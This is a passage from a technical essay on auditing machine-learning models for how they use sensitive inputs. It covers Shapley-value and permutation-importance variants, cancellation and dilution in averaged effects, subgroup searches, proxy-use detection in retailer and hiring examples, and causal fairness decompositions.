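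The test used a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, an input whose correlation with x₁ was 0.85. The measure was the number of records, out of 500, in which the method gave x₂ a larger score than x₁. The model was then altered by adding 5x₂ to its output outside the region that holds 99.9% of the data. On the data, the altered model was still perfectly accurate.

| Share of records where x₂ scores higher | Original model | Altered outside the data |
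|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley | 0% | over 50% |
| Restricted to Z | 4% | about 10% |

Conditional Shapley values gave x₂ the larger score in more than 30% of records even for the original model. So the restricted method does well on this test, but only if we regard the altered model as still using x₁ alone, although as a function it also uses x₂.

The 4% reflects a drawback of the method, which is that an input the model ignores can get a non-zero score, because fixing that input changes which draws of the other inputs are kept. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an ignored input scores zero if Z allows every combination of the values it allows for each input separately, but correlated data don't meet that condition. In the age and income data, fixing age at 1 leaves only draws with income 1, so in a model that reads only income, the restricted score for age is 0.25, the same as its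 conditional Shapley value. In their tests, the two methods gave very similar results once the correlation reached 0.99.

Taufiq and colleagues defend the non-zero score by constructing a new model, which multiplies the original model's output by a function that is 1 inside Z and 0 outside. The two models give the same outputs inside Z, but the new one depends on the supposedly unused input, because that input helps determine whether a record is in Z. They conclude that a score of zero would be misleading. That follows only if an audit should treat two models that agree inside Z as the same model, which is the point in dispute.

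Borgonovo and colleagues restrict permutation importance to altered records that resemble real ones. To alter an input, they use ranks to convert every column to a bell curve, predict the chosen column from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, add them back and undo the conversion. A second version uses knockoffs, synthetic columns constructed to have the same correlations as the real ones. The altered records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between inputs is a Gaussian copula, meaning that it looks like that of a multivariate bell curve after the conversion.

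Their most striking results come from a standard dataset of 506 housing records from Boston, with prices in thousands of dollars. They fitted a linear regression with interactions between pairs of inputs, which explained about 92% of the variation in held-out prices. Free shuffling gave the zoning variable an importance of about 220, the highest of all. Shuffling only the prediction errors reduced it to 0.72, and property tax and access to highways became the most important inputs. For one home with a price of 8.8 and a predicted price of 6.0, SHAP gave the tax rate a score of 448, which the software computed using predictions as low as −1,000. Scores of this size are useless for explaining the prediction, although they do show that the regression fails badly on combinations of inputs unlike those in the data. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

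The two restricted methods also disagree with each other. Knockoffs still gave the zoning variable an importance of 54, about 75 times the figure from shuffling prediction errors. In theory, both methods estimate the same quantity, so at least one must be far off here, perhaps because the housing data don't fit the assumed form of dependence.

The larger sacrifice appears in Hooker and Mentch's ten-input test, which Borgonovo and colleagues repeated. When the correlation between the first two inputs rises from 0 to 0.9, the exact restricted importance of each falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332, although each still has a weight of 1 in the equation. Both then score lower than an input with a weight of 0.5, which scores 0.0438. Borgonovo and colleagues describe their measure as the unique contribution of an input, excluding what the others also provide. Like other conditional redraws, it can therefore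 give a heavily weighted input a low score.

Zhu and Apley consider such underestimates just as worrying as extrapolation, and try to avoid both by changing the input in small steps. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which they introduced in 2020, divide an input's range into short intervals. For the records in each interval, the analyst moves the input from one end to the other, notes the change in the output, and adds up the changes across the range. Altered records stay close to real ones, and an input the model ignores gets exactly zero. Their 2025 measure accumulates the steps along many separate paths, to keep interactions that averaging would hide, and uses the variance of the results as the score. For a linear model, the score is the input's squared weight times its variance, regardless of how the inputs are correlated.

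Borgonovo and colleagues also built two indices from ALE plots. One gave values and rankings far from the exact ones and was still affected by extrapolation. The other gave the correlated inputs the same importance as uncorrelated inputs with equal weights, which is right for an auditor interested in use. Both depend on how finely the analyst divides each input's range.

Small steps help with age or income, but for a two-valued field such as sex, the only possible step is a full switch, which again turns the pregnant woman into a pregnant man.

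For such fields, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, replace the whole record. They match each woman with a similar man using optimal transport, which minimises the total difference between partners, and list the women whose decisions differ from their partners'. The model only receives records that resemble real ones, but sex is no longer the only thing that changes. In the moving company's data, 20 more men than women can lift 40 kg, so at least 20 women who can't must have partners who can. The single-bar program rejects those women and accepts their partners, although it never reads the sex field. Black and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't establish causation, and suggest following it up with a tool such as QII, which again runs the model on altered records, to find out which input is responsible.

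## Why one average can mislead

An influence measure can mislead even when every altered record could belong to a real person, because it averages over people whom the model treats differently. Suppose a lender works in two regions and its model has two inputs, the region and a sensitive yes-or-no field A. The model approves only applicants with A = 1 in the North and only those with A = 0 in the South. Half the applicants live in each region, and in both regions half have A = 1. In the table, the effect of A is the decision a record gets with A = 1 minus the decision it gets with A = 0, where 1 means approval and 0 means rejection.

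| Applicants | Share | Decision | Decision after switching A | Effect of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, A = 1 | 25% | approve | reject | +1 |
| North, A = 0 | 25% | reject | approve | +1 |
| South, A = 1 | 25% | reject | approve | −1 |
| South, A = 0 | 25% | approve | reject | −1 |

The average effect is zero, and the approval rate is 50% for both values of A. An auditor relying on either figure would find no dependence on A, although changing A would reverse every applicant's decision. Average unary QII, the probability that a random redraw of A changes the decision, detects the dependence. Its value is 0.5, the maximum for a field with two values. The signed versions of QII miss the dependence because a redraw leaves both groups' approval rates at 50% and the gap between them at zero.

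### Cancellation, dilution and the make-up of the population

Three variations on the example show other ways an average can mislead. In the last row, the lender's model uses A only for the 2% of applicants without a permanent address. It approves those applicants if A = 1 and decides everyone else's applications based on income.

| Model and population | Average effect of A | Decisions changed by switching A | Average unary QII |
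|---|---|---|---|
| North and South, balanced | 0 | 100% | 0.50 |
| North and South, 80% in the North | 0.60 | 100% | 0.50 |
| North and South, A = 1 for 10% | 0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| A used only for 2% of applicants | 0.02 | 2% | 0.01 |

The zeros occur because positive and negative effects cancel in the sum, even though an approval in the North does nothing for a rejected applicant in the South. Counting how many decisions change avoids this problem.

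The problem in the last row is dilution, and counting doesn't help because there are no opposite signs. Decisions for 200 of the 10,000 applicants depend only on A, but averaging over all the applicants gives 2%. A model that used A to break ties for 200 people spread evenly across the population would get the same score. The average can therefore be the same whether A has a small influence that any applicant might encounter or completely determines the decisions for one group.

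The scores also depend on the make-up of the population. With 80% of applicants in the North, the average effect is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, so a lender could turn a clean audit into an alarming one by opening more northern branches. Average unary QII isn't affected by that change, but it depends on how common A is. In the North and South model it always equals its maximum, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of applicants with A = 1, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.18 when p falls from 0.5 to 0.1, although the model is the same. Dividing by the maximum removes this dependence on p. For any yes-or-no field, the result is the unweighted average of two shares, the share of people with A = 1 whose decision would change if A were switched and the corresponding share of people with A = 0. That average can still change with the population. If the share of applicants without a permanent address doubled,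 the score in the last row would double too.

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "aggregation bias" for the error of reading an average effect as the effect on each individual. The usual cause is an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. If a credit score adds 5 points for A = 1, the effect is 5 for everyone, so the average matches each person's effect. But once the lender applies a cut-off, those 5 points change the decision only for people whose score is within 5 points of it. A measure based on decisions therefore averages over unequal effects even when the underlying score has no interactions.

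### Why faithful weighting doesn't help

Distribution linearity, one of the three axioms that Leino and colleagues proposed, requires the influence over a mixed population to be the weighted average of the influences over its parts. For the balanced lender this gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. For the lender that uses A only for a small group it gives 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. Any measure that satisfies the axiom and gives the groups these scores separately must therefore show cancellation, dilution and a score that changes with the regional mix. The average effect is the only measure that satisfies all three axioms, so anyone who accepts them has to accept a score of zero for the North and South model.

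The axiom requires each group to count in proportion to its size, which is sensible for an average. But it allows the groups to differ, and an average is informative about individuals only if the groups are similar.

Average unary QII does not satisfy distribution linearity. If everyone has A = 1, or everyone has A = 0, every redraw returns the same value and the score is 0. Linearity requires an equal mix of these two populations to score 0 as well, but it scores 0.5 for the North and South model. An auditor can restore linearity by always drawing the replacement from the same fixed distribution, such as half ones and half zeros. This also stops the score from depending on how common each value of A is, but averaging still dilutes the effect on the 2% group just as much.

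### What happens in trained models and in hiring

Models can learn effects that cancel out in an average. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, simulated an outcome that rises by 6 for each unit increase in one input when a second input is positive, and falls by 6 when the second input is negative. They trained a random forest on 1,000 records and plotted its average prediction against the first input. The average curve was almost flat, but the curves for individual records clearly sloped, some upwards and some downwards.

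Herbinger and colleagues looked for a similar effect in 3,373 records of Black and white criminal defendants, collected by the newsroom ProPublica. They trained a support vector machine to predict whether a defendant's COMPAS score for risk of violent reoffending was high or low. Its inputs were age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender. On average, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and for women than for men.

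Their method then split the defendants at about age 32, and split each group again by number of prior crimes. This removed 86% of the variation in individual effects that came from interactions. Ethnicity and gender still made little difference for older defendants with few prior crimes and younger ones with many. They made more difference for older defendants with many prior crimes and younger ones with few. This is probably because age and record already settle the prediction for the first two groups, while the other two are closer to the borderline, where small influences matter.

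This looks like dilution, since the average combines groups with slight effects and groups with larger ones. But the evidence concerns a stand-in model, so, as Herbinger and colleagues say, it doesn't support conclusions about how the commercial COMPAS program works. They also used the same records to choose the four groups and to compare the effects within them, which tends to exaggerate differences.

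Human decisions can be just as uneven. In *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) reanalysed a well-known experiment, published in 2004, in which researchers answered job advertisements with 4,870 fictitious résumés and randomly assigned them Black-sounding or white-sounding names. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names.

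Zhang and colleagues estimated how often the employers' decision differed from the "desert decision", the one an applicant deserved based on the résumé. The overall figure was 1.6% (95% confidence interval 0.85% to 2.36%). They also estimated the probability that an employer would turn down an applicant with a Black-sounding name who deserved a callback. This probability was close to zero for most résumés but around 60% for a cluster of 100 to 200, almost all of which were for sales representative jobs.

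Comparing 1.6% with 60% overstates the concentration, because 1.6% is a share of all résumés and 60% is a share of only those that deserved a callback. If one applicant in ten deserved a callback, a 60% refusal rate among them would affect 6 résumés in 100. The estimates also rest on assumptions about a decision that nobody observes, including that employers never favour an applicant for having a Black-sounding name. Still, the finding is a good reason to break down the overall figure by occupation, and a new experiment could easily check that breakdown.

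### A zero mean and the probability of individual unfairness

Developers who train a model to have an average effect of zero run into the same problem. Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, consider two decisions for each person: the one the model would make if A were 0, and the one it would make if A were 1 along those causal pathways that count as unfair. Let α and β be the shares of people approved in the two cases. The mean unfair effect is β − α. The probability of individual unfairness (PIU) is the probability that the two decisions differ for the same person. Chikahara and colleagues show that

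|α − β| ≤ PIU ≤ min(β, 1 − α) + min(α, 1 − β)

If α and β are both 0.5, the mean unfair effect is zero, but the PIU can be anything from 0 to 1. If A has no effect on where people live, the lender's model has α = β = 0.5 and a PIU of 1. A model that approved everyone in the North and nobody in the South would then have the same α and β but a PIU of 0, because it doesn't use A. Since β − α is zero for both models, no constraint on that difference can distinguish them.

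Averaging the absolute values of the unfair effects would solve this, but Chikahara and colleagues explain that this average can't be computed from the data alone. In their hiring example, the model uses both gender and number of children, and gender affects the number of children. The data include how many children a woman has, but not how many she would have had as a man, so computing both decisions for her requires equations describing how the features arise. An auditor who only changes the gender field doesn't need these equations, because the other inputs stay the same.

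Since they can't compute the PIU, Chikahara and colleagues train the model to reduce an upper bound on it:

PIU ≤ 2[α(1 − β) + β(1 − α)]

They tested this on simulated hiring data, with 5,000 training records in each of ten runs. Because they knew the equations behind the data, they could calculate the true PIU. A method that constrained only the mean unfair effect brought that effect close to zero, but individual unfairness remained. Their own method brought both close to zero, with some loss of accuracy.

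The guarantee is hard to get, because the bound is small only if α and β are both close to 0 or both close to 1. If the two are equal, the model has to approve fewer than 3% of people or more than 97% to guarantee a PIU below 0.1. A lender that approves half its applicants gets a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing, even if its model ignores A and everything A affects. The bound is therefore a useful warning that individuals can still be affected when the mean is zero, but it isn't a practical target for most lenders or employers.

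### Looking at individual effects

The simplest remedy for cancellation is to report both the share of people who would do better with A = 1 and the share who would do worse. This requires no extra model runs once the auditor has switched A in every record. The difference between the two shares is the average effect, and their sum is the share of decisions that change. For the North and South model, both shares are 50%. For yes-or-no decisions, the two shares give the full distribution of individual effects, but they don't show who is in each group.

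Scores are harder to summarise because individual effects can have any size. One option is to average their absolute values. This satisfies two of the three axioms, distribution linearity and distributional marginality (only behaviour where data occur should count). It violates linear agreement because an input with a weight of −2 now scores 2, which hides the direction of the effect. Absolute values also turn noise into apparent influence. If A has no effect but each estimated effect has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the average absolute effect will be about 0.04, however many records the auditor uses. Dilution also remains, because people with an effect of zero still pull the average down.

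Quantiles can show an effect on a small group that an average hides, provided the auditor picks a high enough quantile. In the example where A affects the output for only 2% of applicants, the 95th percentile of the absolute effects is 0 and the 99th is 1. High quantiles are also unstable in small samples. With 500 records, only five lie above the 99th percentile.

For an input with many values, such as age, the auditor can draw a curve for each person that shows how the output changes as that input varies and the rest of the record stays fixed. Molnar and colleagues recommend plotting these individual curves alongside the average. The plots show whether the input's effect differs from person to person, but not which other input is responsible for the difference. Parts of a curve may also describe combinations of inputs that never occur.

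### Searching for the groups

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, automate the next step, finding groups of people whose curves have the same shape. The method first shifts each curve so that its mean is zero, because only the shape matters. It then tries every way of dividing the data in two by a cut-off on one of the other inputs. For each division, it adds up the squared distances between the individual curves and their group's average curve, and it keeps the division with the smallest total. It then repeats this within each group.

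For 100 applicants to the North and South lender, each shifted curve runs from −0.5 to +0.5 in the North and from +0.5 to −0.5 in the South. The overall average curve is flat at zero, so each applicant contributes 0.25 + 0.25 and the total is 50. Splitting the applicants by region reduces the total to zero, because all the curves within a region are identical. The report on A would then list two effects, +1 in the North and −1 in the South.

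In the more complicated test case in *REPID*, the effect of one input on the outcome is −8, 0, 8 or 16 per unit, depending on two other inputs. Each effect applies to a quarter of the records, so the average is 4, which is not the effect for any record. An older method, which clusters similar curves and then looks for what explains the clusters, worked well on this example with two clusters, but with five it produced groups whose members still had clearly different curves.

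The search tests one division at a time, so it can miss some patterns. Suppose the direction of A's effect depended on region and employment status together, with equal numbers of positive and negative effects in each region and in each employment status. No single division would then reduce the total, and the search would stop without finding anything. It also can't find a group that the available inputs don't describe.

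The number of groups the search finds also depends on how it measures individual effects. In the 2023 paper, Herbinger and colleagues simulated 1,000 records in which an input had five different slopes, depending on four other inputs, and repeated the experiment 30 times. The search typically found five groups when it used individual curves, but only two when it used Shapley values calculated once at the start. Shapley values divide an interaction among all the inputs involved, so an interaction between several inputs adds little to any one input's score. In the North and South model, for instance, A's Shapley value is +0.25 or −0.25 for each applicant, and the region gets the same amount.

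*Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) presents software that identifies which inputs need such a breakdown. It compares an input's importance (how much its average curve varies) with its heterogeneity (how far the individual curves spread around that average). For A in the North and South model, the importance is 0 and the heterogeneity is 0.5, so the flat average curve hides differences between the individual curves.

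The software also reports how much of the variation in a model's output the curves reproduce. Gkolemis and colleagues tried it on a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, where one average curve per input reproduced 70.3% of the variation. Separate curves for subgroups, mainly for the effect of the hour on working days and on other days, raised this to 90.2%. The software rejects divisions that add less than one percentage point, including those that repeat what an earlier division captured. For example, dividing the effect of "working day" would have added 5.5 points on its own, but it added nothing once the effect of the hour had been divided.

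This rule keeps the report short, but it reintroduces dilution, because the share of variation explained is an average over the population. Suppose a model bases its decision on A for one applicant in 200 and on income for everyone else, where A and income are independent and each splits the applicants in half. Separating out the affected applicants raises the share of variation explained by only about half a percentage point, so the software would reject the division. An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore lower the threshold for a sensitive input, or name the groups of concern in advance.

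### Small groups and chance findings

Averages mislead most about small groups, for which the evidence is also weakest. A sample of 1,000 applicants contains about 20 people from a group that makes up 2% of the population. If switching A changes the decision for none of them, the true rate in the group could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes a further problem with searching through many groups. Small groups are easy to discover by chance, and ordinary confidence intervals overstate the evidence when an analyst uses the same data to find a group and to measure it.

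Molnar and colleagues calculate that if an analyst tests 50 inputs at the 5% level and none of them matters, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, assuming the tests are independent. The same calculation applies to 50 subgroups. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each test has to reach 0.1% instead of 5%. This makes real effects in small groups harder to detect.

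How serious this is depends on what the auditor is studying. If a fixed model always returns the same decision for the same input, a decision that changes when the auditor switches A proves that the model uses A for that person. Chance matters only when the auditor generalises to people outside the sample, for example by claiming that the rate is higher in one group than in another. If the data cover everyone the model has assessed, there may be no one else to generalise to. In the hiring experiment, each employer's response to a résumé is partly luck, so chance could produce an apparent cluster even if all occupations were alike.

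Searches for groups can find patterns that aren't in the process that generated the data. Herbinger and colleagues simulated an outcome in which two inputs interact, while a third is a noisy copy of one of them and a fourth is irrelevant. With 300 or 500 records, their 2023 method also divided the data by the copy, and sometimes by the irrelevant input. A preliminary test for interactions eliminated nearly all of these divisions, but it requires shuffling the outcomes and retraining the model many times, which an outside auditor usually can't do. Some of the extra divisions may have correctly described what the model had learned.

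A simpler precaution is to find the groups in one half of the data and measure the effects in the other. This leaves fewer records for each task, and a rare group may hardly appear in one of the halves. Bi and colleagues also describe partial pooling, which makes estimates more stable by moving each group's estimate towards the overall average. Estimates for groups with fewer observations move further. But if a model treats a small group very differently, partial pooling pulls that group's estimate towards the majority, so an auditor should report the unadjusted figure as well.

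Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, separate the error in an average curve into parts that come from the model and parts that come from estimating the curve on limited data. For a fixed model and n independent records, the variance due to sampling is

Var(average curve) = (1/n) × Var(individual curves)

at each value of the input. Once the curves have been shifted to a common level, any variance between them comes from interactions, so averages are least precise in just those cases where they are most misleading. In the North and South model the individual effects are +1 and −1, with a variance of 1. An average over 100 random applicants has a standard error of 0.1 and could easily come out at 0.15 or −0.15. Within the North, every effect is +1 and the error is zero, even with half as many records. Dividing the data therefore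 doesn't always make estimates less precise. It can improve them if the division follows a real difference in the model's behaviour.

Heiß and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with two types of model, each trained once with good settings and once so that it overfitted (fitted the noise in its training data). For an overfitted model trained on about 1,000 records, the sampling variance of one average curve was 0.0146 when they estimated the curve on 250 separate records. When they used all 1,250 records both to train the model and to estimate the curve, the variance was 0.0029. Using five times as many records for the curve thus cut the variance fivefold, as the formula predicts. Reusing the training data caused no noticeable bias in the average curves. The total variance in the second case was much larger, 0.0862, and most of it came from differences between models trained on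 different samples. Those differences matter to a developer who wants to know what a training procedure tends to produce, but not to an auditor of one deployed model. Averaging over five models, each trained on four-fifths of the data, cut the total variance to 0.0460.

### When an average is the right number

People need an average when a decision concerns the whole population. If a city scores 20,000 residents a year and switching A would change 2% of the model's decisions, removing A could affect up to about 400 people across all groups. That figure helps the city decide whether retraining the model is worth the cost.

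The signed average is still useful for some purposes. For example, a lender's finance department may want to know how many more loans the company would make if every applicant had A = 1 instead of A = 0. For the North and South model, the answer is none. Cancellation is correct here because an extra loan in one region offsets a lost one in the other.

An average is also harder to manipulate than a list of subgroups, from which an auditor or a company could pick the most convenient result. Bi and colleagues consider a single model for everyone a useful starting point when the relationship is stable enough across people. For a sensitive input, the auditor can check this by reporting the spread of individual effects next to the average. If the spread is small, the average describes nearly everyone and the auditor doesn't need to search for subgroups.

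A complaint from one applicant is about how the model treated that applicant. Zhang and colleagues quote a 1996 US appeals court ruling that the central issue in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. For a rejected applicant in the South with A = 1, the lender's model would have approved the same record with A = 0. Its approvals of other applicants in the North do not change that.

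## What a score of zero leaves open

Suppose the lender that operates in the North and the South deletes field A from its records and retrains its model. The new model takes only the other inputs, y, so there is no A to change. The average effect of A, its average unary QII and its effect on each applicant are therefore all zero, which is correct for the field. But if the other inputs determine A, so that A = g(y) for everyone, retraining can produce f(g(y), y), which still sorts people by A and makes the same decision about every applicant as the old model, f(A, y).

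Real records seldom determine a sensitive attribute exactly, but they can approximate it well enough for a model to use. In 2016, Datta and colleagues retrained classifiers without sex as an input, and the decisions remained about as closely associated with sex as before. That association doesn't prove that a model reconstructs sex, however, because the moving company's single-bar program considers only strength and also hires more men.

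### Four retailers

In 2012 the American department store Target drew criticism for using customers' purchases to predict which of them were pregnant, then marketing baby products to those customers. Datta and colleagues based four examples on the case in their 2017 paper. To put numbers on these examples, suppose each customer has bought one of four equally common products. Pregnant customers buy only prenatal vitamins or scent-free lotion, and the others buy only alcohol or camping gear. Half of each group look at advertisements and half ignore them.

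| Version | Who gets the baby advertisement | Pregnant customers | Others | QII of the pregnancy field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | customers whose pharmacy record shows a pregnancy | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Inferred use | buyers of vitamins or lotion | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| No use | buyers of vitamins or camping gear | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Masked use | buyers of vitamins or lotion who look at advertisements, and other customers who ignore them | 50% | 50% | 0 |

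The masked version hides the targeting by sending advertisements to people who won't look at them. (For the association to vanish completely, the retailer must also skip the pregnant customers who ignore advertisements, which costs it nothing.)

Changing the pregnancy field exposes only the first retailer, and comparing the two groups exposes the first two. Neither method distinguishes masked use from no use, although of the two programs, only the masked one sorts customers by pregnancy.

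### Association and influence inside the program

To separate them, Datta and colleagues split the program into a part p₁, which computes an intermediate result, and the remainder p₂, which takes that result as an extra input. A program makes proxy use of an attribute if, for some split, the result of p₁ is a proxy for the attribute and influences the output of p₂. In the masked program, the test "bought vitamins or lotion" coincides with pregnancy, and reversing its result reverses who gets the advertisement. The test "bought vitamins or camping gear" also affects the output but is independent of pregnancy.

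Since perfect proxies are rare, Datta and colleagues measure both properties on a scale. For the association between a result R and an attribute Z they use normalised mutual information:

d(R, Z) = 1 − [H(R | Z) + H(Z | R)] / H(R, Z)

Here H(R | Z) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about R once Z is known, and H(R, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The value is 1 if R and Z determine each other and 0 if they are independent. For example, if two yes-or-no variables each split the population in half, the value is about 0.10 when they agree for 75% of people and 0.36 when they agree for 90%.

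The influence of the result is its average unary QII, with X and X′ as two independent random records:

ι(p₁, p₂) = P( p₂(X, p₁(X)) ≠ p₂(X, p₁(X′)) )

A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use of Z if, for some split, d is at least ε and ι is above δ. For the test in the masked program, d is 1 and ι is 0.5.

The association has to run in both directions because, with enough inputs, a model's data will predict almost any attribute. Suppose a purchase history has 1,024 equally common values, half of which occur only among pregnant customers. The history predicts pregnancy perfectly, so under a one-way definition, any model that relies on purchase histories would count as using pregnancy. But knowing that a customer is pregnant still leaves 9 of the history's 10 bits undetermined, so d is 0.1, compared with 1 for a test that extracts pregnancy from the history. Likewise, if only the last digit of a zip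 code is a proxy for race, the two-way definition identifies that digit, not the whole code, as the proxy.

### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

A definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs would be more convenient, since an auditor could apply it without the code. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can have all four of these properties:

- If the attribute is an influential input, the model uses it (explicit use).
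- If a model uses the attribute, it still does after the developer replaces one input with a calculation that always gives the same value from the other inputs (preprocessing).
- Adding or removing an input that never affects the output makes no difference (dummy).
- If the inputs are independent of the attribute, the model doesn't use it (independence).

For the proof, let x and z be independent coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1. Let y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, which we write as y = x ⊕ z. Any two of the three are independent of each other. The argument then takes four steps:

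1. The model y ⊕ z uses z, because z is an influential input.
2. It still does if we add x as an input that it ignores.
3. Since y always equals x ⊕ z, the model (x ⊕ z) ⊕ z also uses z, by preprocessing.
4. The two z's cancel, so this model always outputs x. Now z is a dummy, and removing it leaves a model that takes only x and supposedly uses z. By independence, it doesn't.

The expressions (x ⊕ z) ⊕ z and x compute the same function, so a definition based on behaviour has to treat them alike. Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by relying on the program's text, where z appears only in the first expression.

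A drawback of the textual definition is that it can classify two programs differently even when they give the same output for every input. For example, it counts (x ⊕ z) ⊕ z as using z because changing only one of the two occurrences of z changes the output, even though changing the input z never does.

Rewriting a model can also hide a proxy. Suppose the masked retailer has a yes-or-no field for each product and uses a decision tree that checks one product at a time. The tree first checks for vitamins, and buyers get the advertisement if they look at advertisements. It then checks the remaining customers for lotion and applies the same rule to buyers. Everyone else gets the advertisement if they ignore advertisements. Each customer gets the same treatment as before, but no step now coincides with pregnancy. The closest are the tests for vitamins and for lotion, each with d = 0.21 and ι =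 0.31.

The innocent program has the same maximum if it tests for vitamins and camping gear separately. Thresholds of 0.1 would therefore flag both programs and thresholds of 0.25 would flag neither, so in this case the scaled definition can't distinguish masked use from no use. Datta and colleagues assume that the program's operator isn't trying to evade detection. The decision tree shows how important that assumption is, although an ordinary training algorithm could produce the same tree even if nobody meant to hide anything.

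### Finding and removing proxies

The detection algorithm calculates d and ι for every expression in the program and reports those that reach both thresholds. A person then judges which are unacceptable. The repair algorithm replaces those expressions, or nearby ones, with constants until no unacceptable proxy remains.

Datta and colleagues tested this on four datasets, each time training the model without the attribute they wanted to protect.

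| Data | Model predicts | Attribute withheld | Proxy found | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, about 48,000 people | high income | marital status | age at most 31, sex coded 0 and capital loss at most $1,882.50 | remove |
| Survey of Indonesian women, 1987 | contraceptive use | religion | education level below 4 | potentially concerning |
| About 700 Portuguese school students | poor grades | alcohol use | study time below 2 on the survey's scale | acceptable |
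| About 10,000 families | having a student loan | health status | number of children | may be inappropriate |
| The same families | having a credit card | health status | income at most $33,315 | acceptable |

The adult data show why deleting fields may not work. The first tree contained a strong proxy for marital status, based on the field "relationship", which was essentially a finer version of marital status. Datta and colleagues deleted that field and retrained, and the new tree combined age, sex and capital loss into another proxy, with thresholds of 0.1 for both d and ι. They call it relatively strong, although two evenly split variables score 0.1 when they agree for only 75% of people. Repairing the expression left most of the tree unchanged, whereas deleting three more fields might have made it much less accurate.

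To get a case with a known answer, Datta and colleagues inserted a tree that predicts alcohol use at random places in a tree that predicts grades. The algorithm checks every expression, so it found the inserted tree every time. After repair, the share of decisions that stayed the same fell linearly as the inserted proxy's influence rose. Removing a weak proxy therefore changes few decisions. The test doesn't show how well the method finds proxies that training has spread over many expressions, each below the thresholds. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation misses these.

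This matters most for neural networks, where an attribute may be spread over many units. Leino and colleagues' method measures each unit's influence, but an auditor would still need to find the combinations of units that encode the attribute. Even in logistic regression, searching for combinations is a problem because the number of ways to group terms grows exponentially with the number of terms. The auditor also needs data on the attribute itself, and few retailers record pregnancy. Datta and colleagues accept that an auditor may have to infer it, and argue that this is justified because the purpose is different.

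### Dividing the gap by causal path

Another approach divides the gap between groups according to how it arose. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, sort the variables into four sets: the sensitive attribute, the outcome Y, the mediators W and the confounders Z. Mediators are variables that the attribute may affect, such as education. Confounders may be associated with the attribute but aren't affected by it, such as age when the attribute is race.

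Let Y(man) be a person's outcome had they been a man, and let Y(man, W(woman)) be the outcome if the decision treated them as a man but their mediators had the values they would have as a woman. The gap between men and women is then the sum of three effects:

direct = P(Y(man, W(woman)) = 1 | woman) − P(Y = 1 | woman)

indirect = P(Y(man) = 1 | woman) − P(Y(man, W(woman)) = 1 | woman)

spurious = P(Y = 1 | man) − P(Y(man) = 1 | woman)

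In one of their examples, half of the women and 70% of the men apply to science departments. The university admits 80% of science applicants and 10% of the rest, regardless of gender. It therefore admits 45% of women and 59% of men, and the whole 14-point gap is indirect. A university that ignored the department and admitted 10% of women and 24% of men would have the same gap, but all of it would be direct.

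If Y is the output of a program that the auditor can run, the direct effect is the average change in output when the auditor changes "woman" to "man" in women's records. The auditor can calculate this without a causal diagram. If the program doesn't use the field, the direct effect is zero, but the indirect and spurious effects can be any size, and calculating them requires a diagram.

All three effects are averages, so positive and negative effects can cancel out within them, as the effects of A do in the North and South model. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore also calculate direct and indirect effects separately for subgroups, such as age groups.

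The same step detects the masked retailer, if we assume that pregnancy changes what people buy. The indirect effect of pregnancy on getting the advertisement is zero overall, but it is +100 points for customers who look at advertisements and −100 points for those who ignore them. An analyst could find this without the program's text, which is an advantage over the textual definition, but would have to think of splitting customers by whether they look at advertisements. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) automates a related search. It looks for groups in which the other recorded features no longer affect the outcome, so that any remaining gap is a direct effect.

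Observational data limit how far an analyst can narrow the group. If the causal diagram is correct, the data determine the effects for groups defined by confounders, such as age, but generally not for groups defined by mediators, such as education. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that they generally don't determine the effect for one person either.

An analyst can also treat paths differently. In the hiring example from Chikahara and colleagues, the job is physically demanding, and gender affects physical strength M as well as the number of children D. An employer may fairly reject applicants for lack of strength, but not because they have children or might have them. With Q for qualifications and 1 for male, the unfair effect on an applicant is

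h(1, Q, D(1), M(0)) − h(0, Q, D(0), M(0))

where h is the model. Gender and the number of children take the values for a man in the first term, while strength keeps its value for a woman in both. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) proposes a general rule, that every path not justified by business necessity must have an effect of zero. So here people judge causal paths, whereas Datta and colleagues ask them to judge expressions in a program.

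A small effect on a score can become a large effect on decisions. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives the example of a company that has hired 49% of women and 51% of men in the past, and whose new model has gender as its only input. The most accurate score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man, so a cut-off of 0.5 rejects all the women and accepts all the men, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100. The paper divides each of the three effects into a part already present in past outcomes and a part the cut-off adds. An auditor who finds a small direct effect on a score should therefore measure the effect on decisions as well.

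### What the diagram assumes

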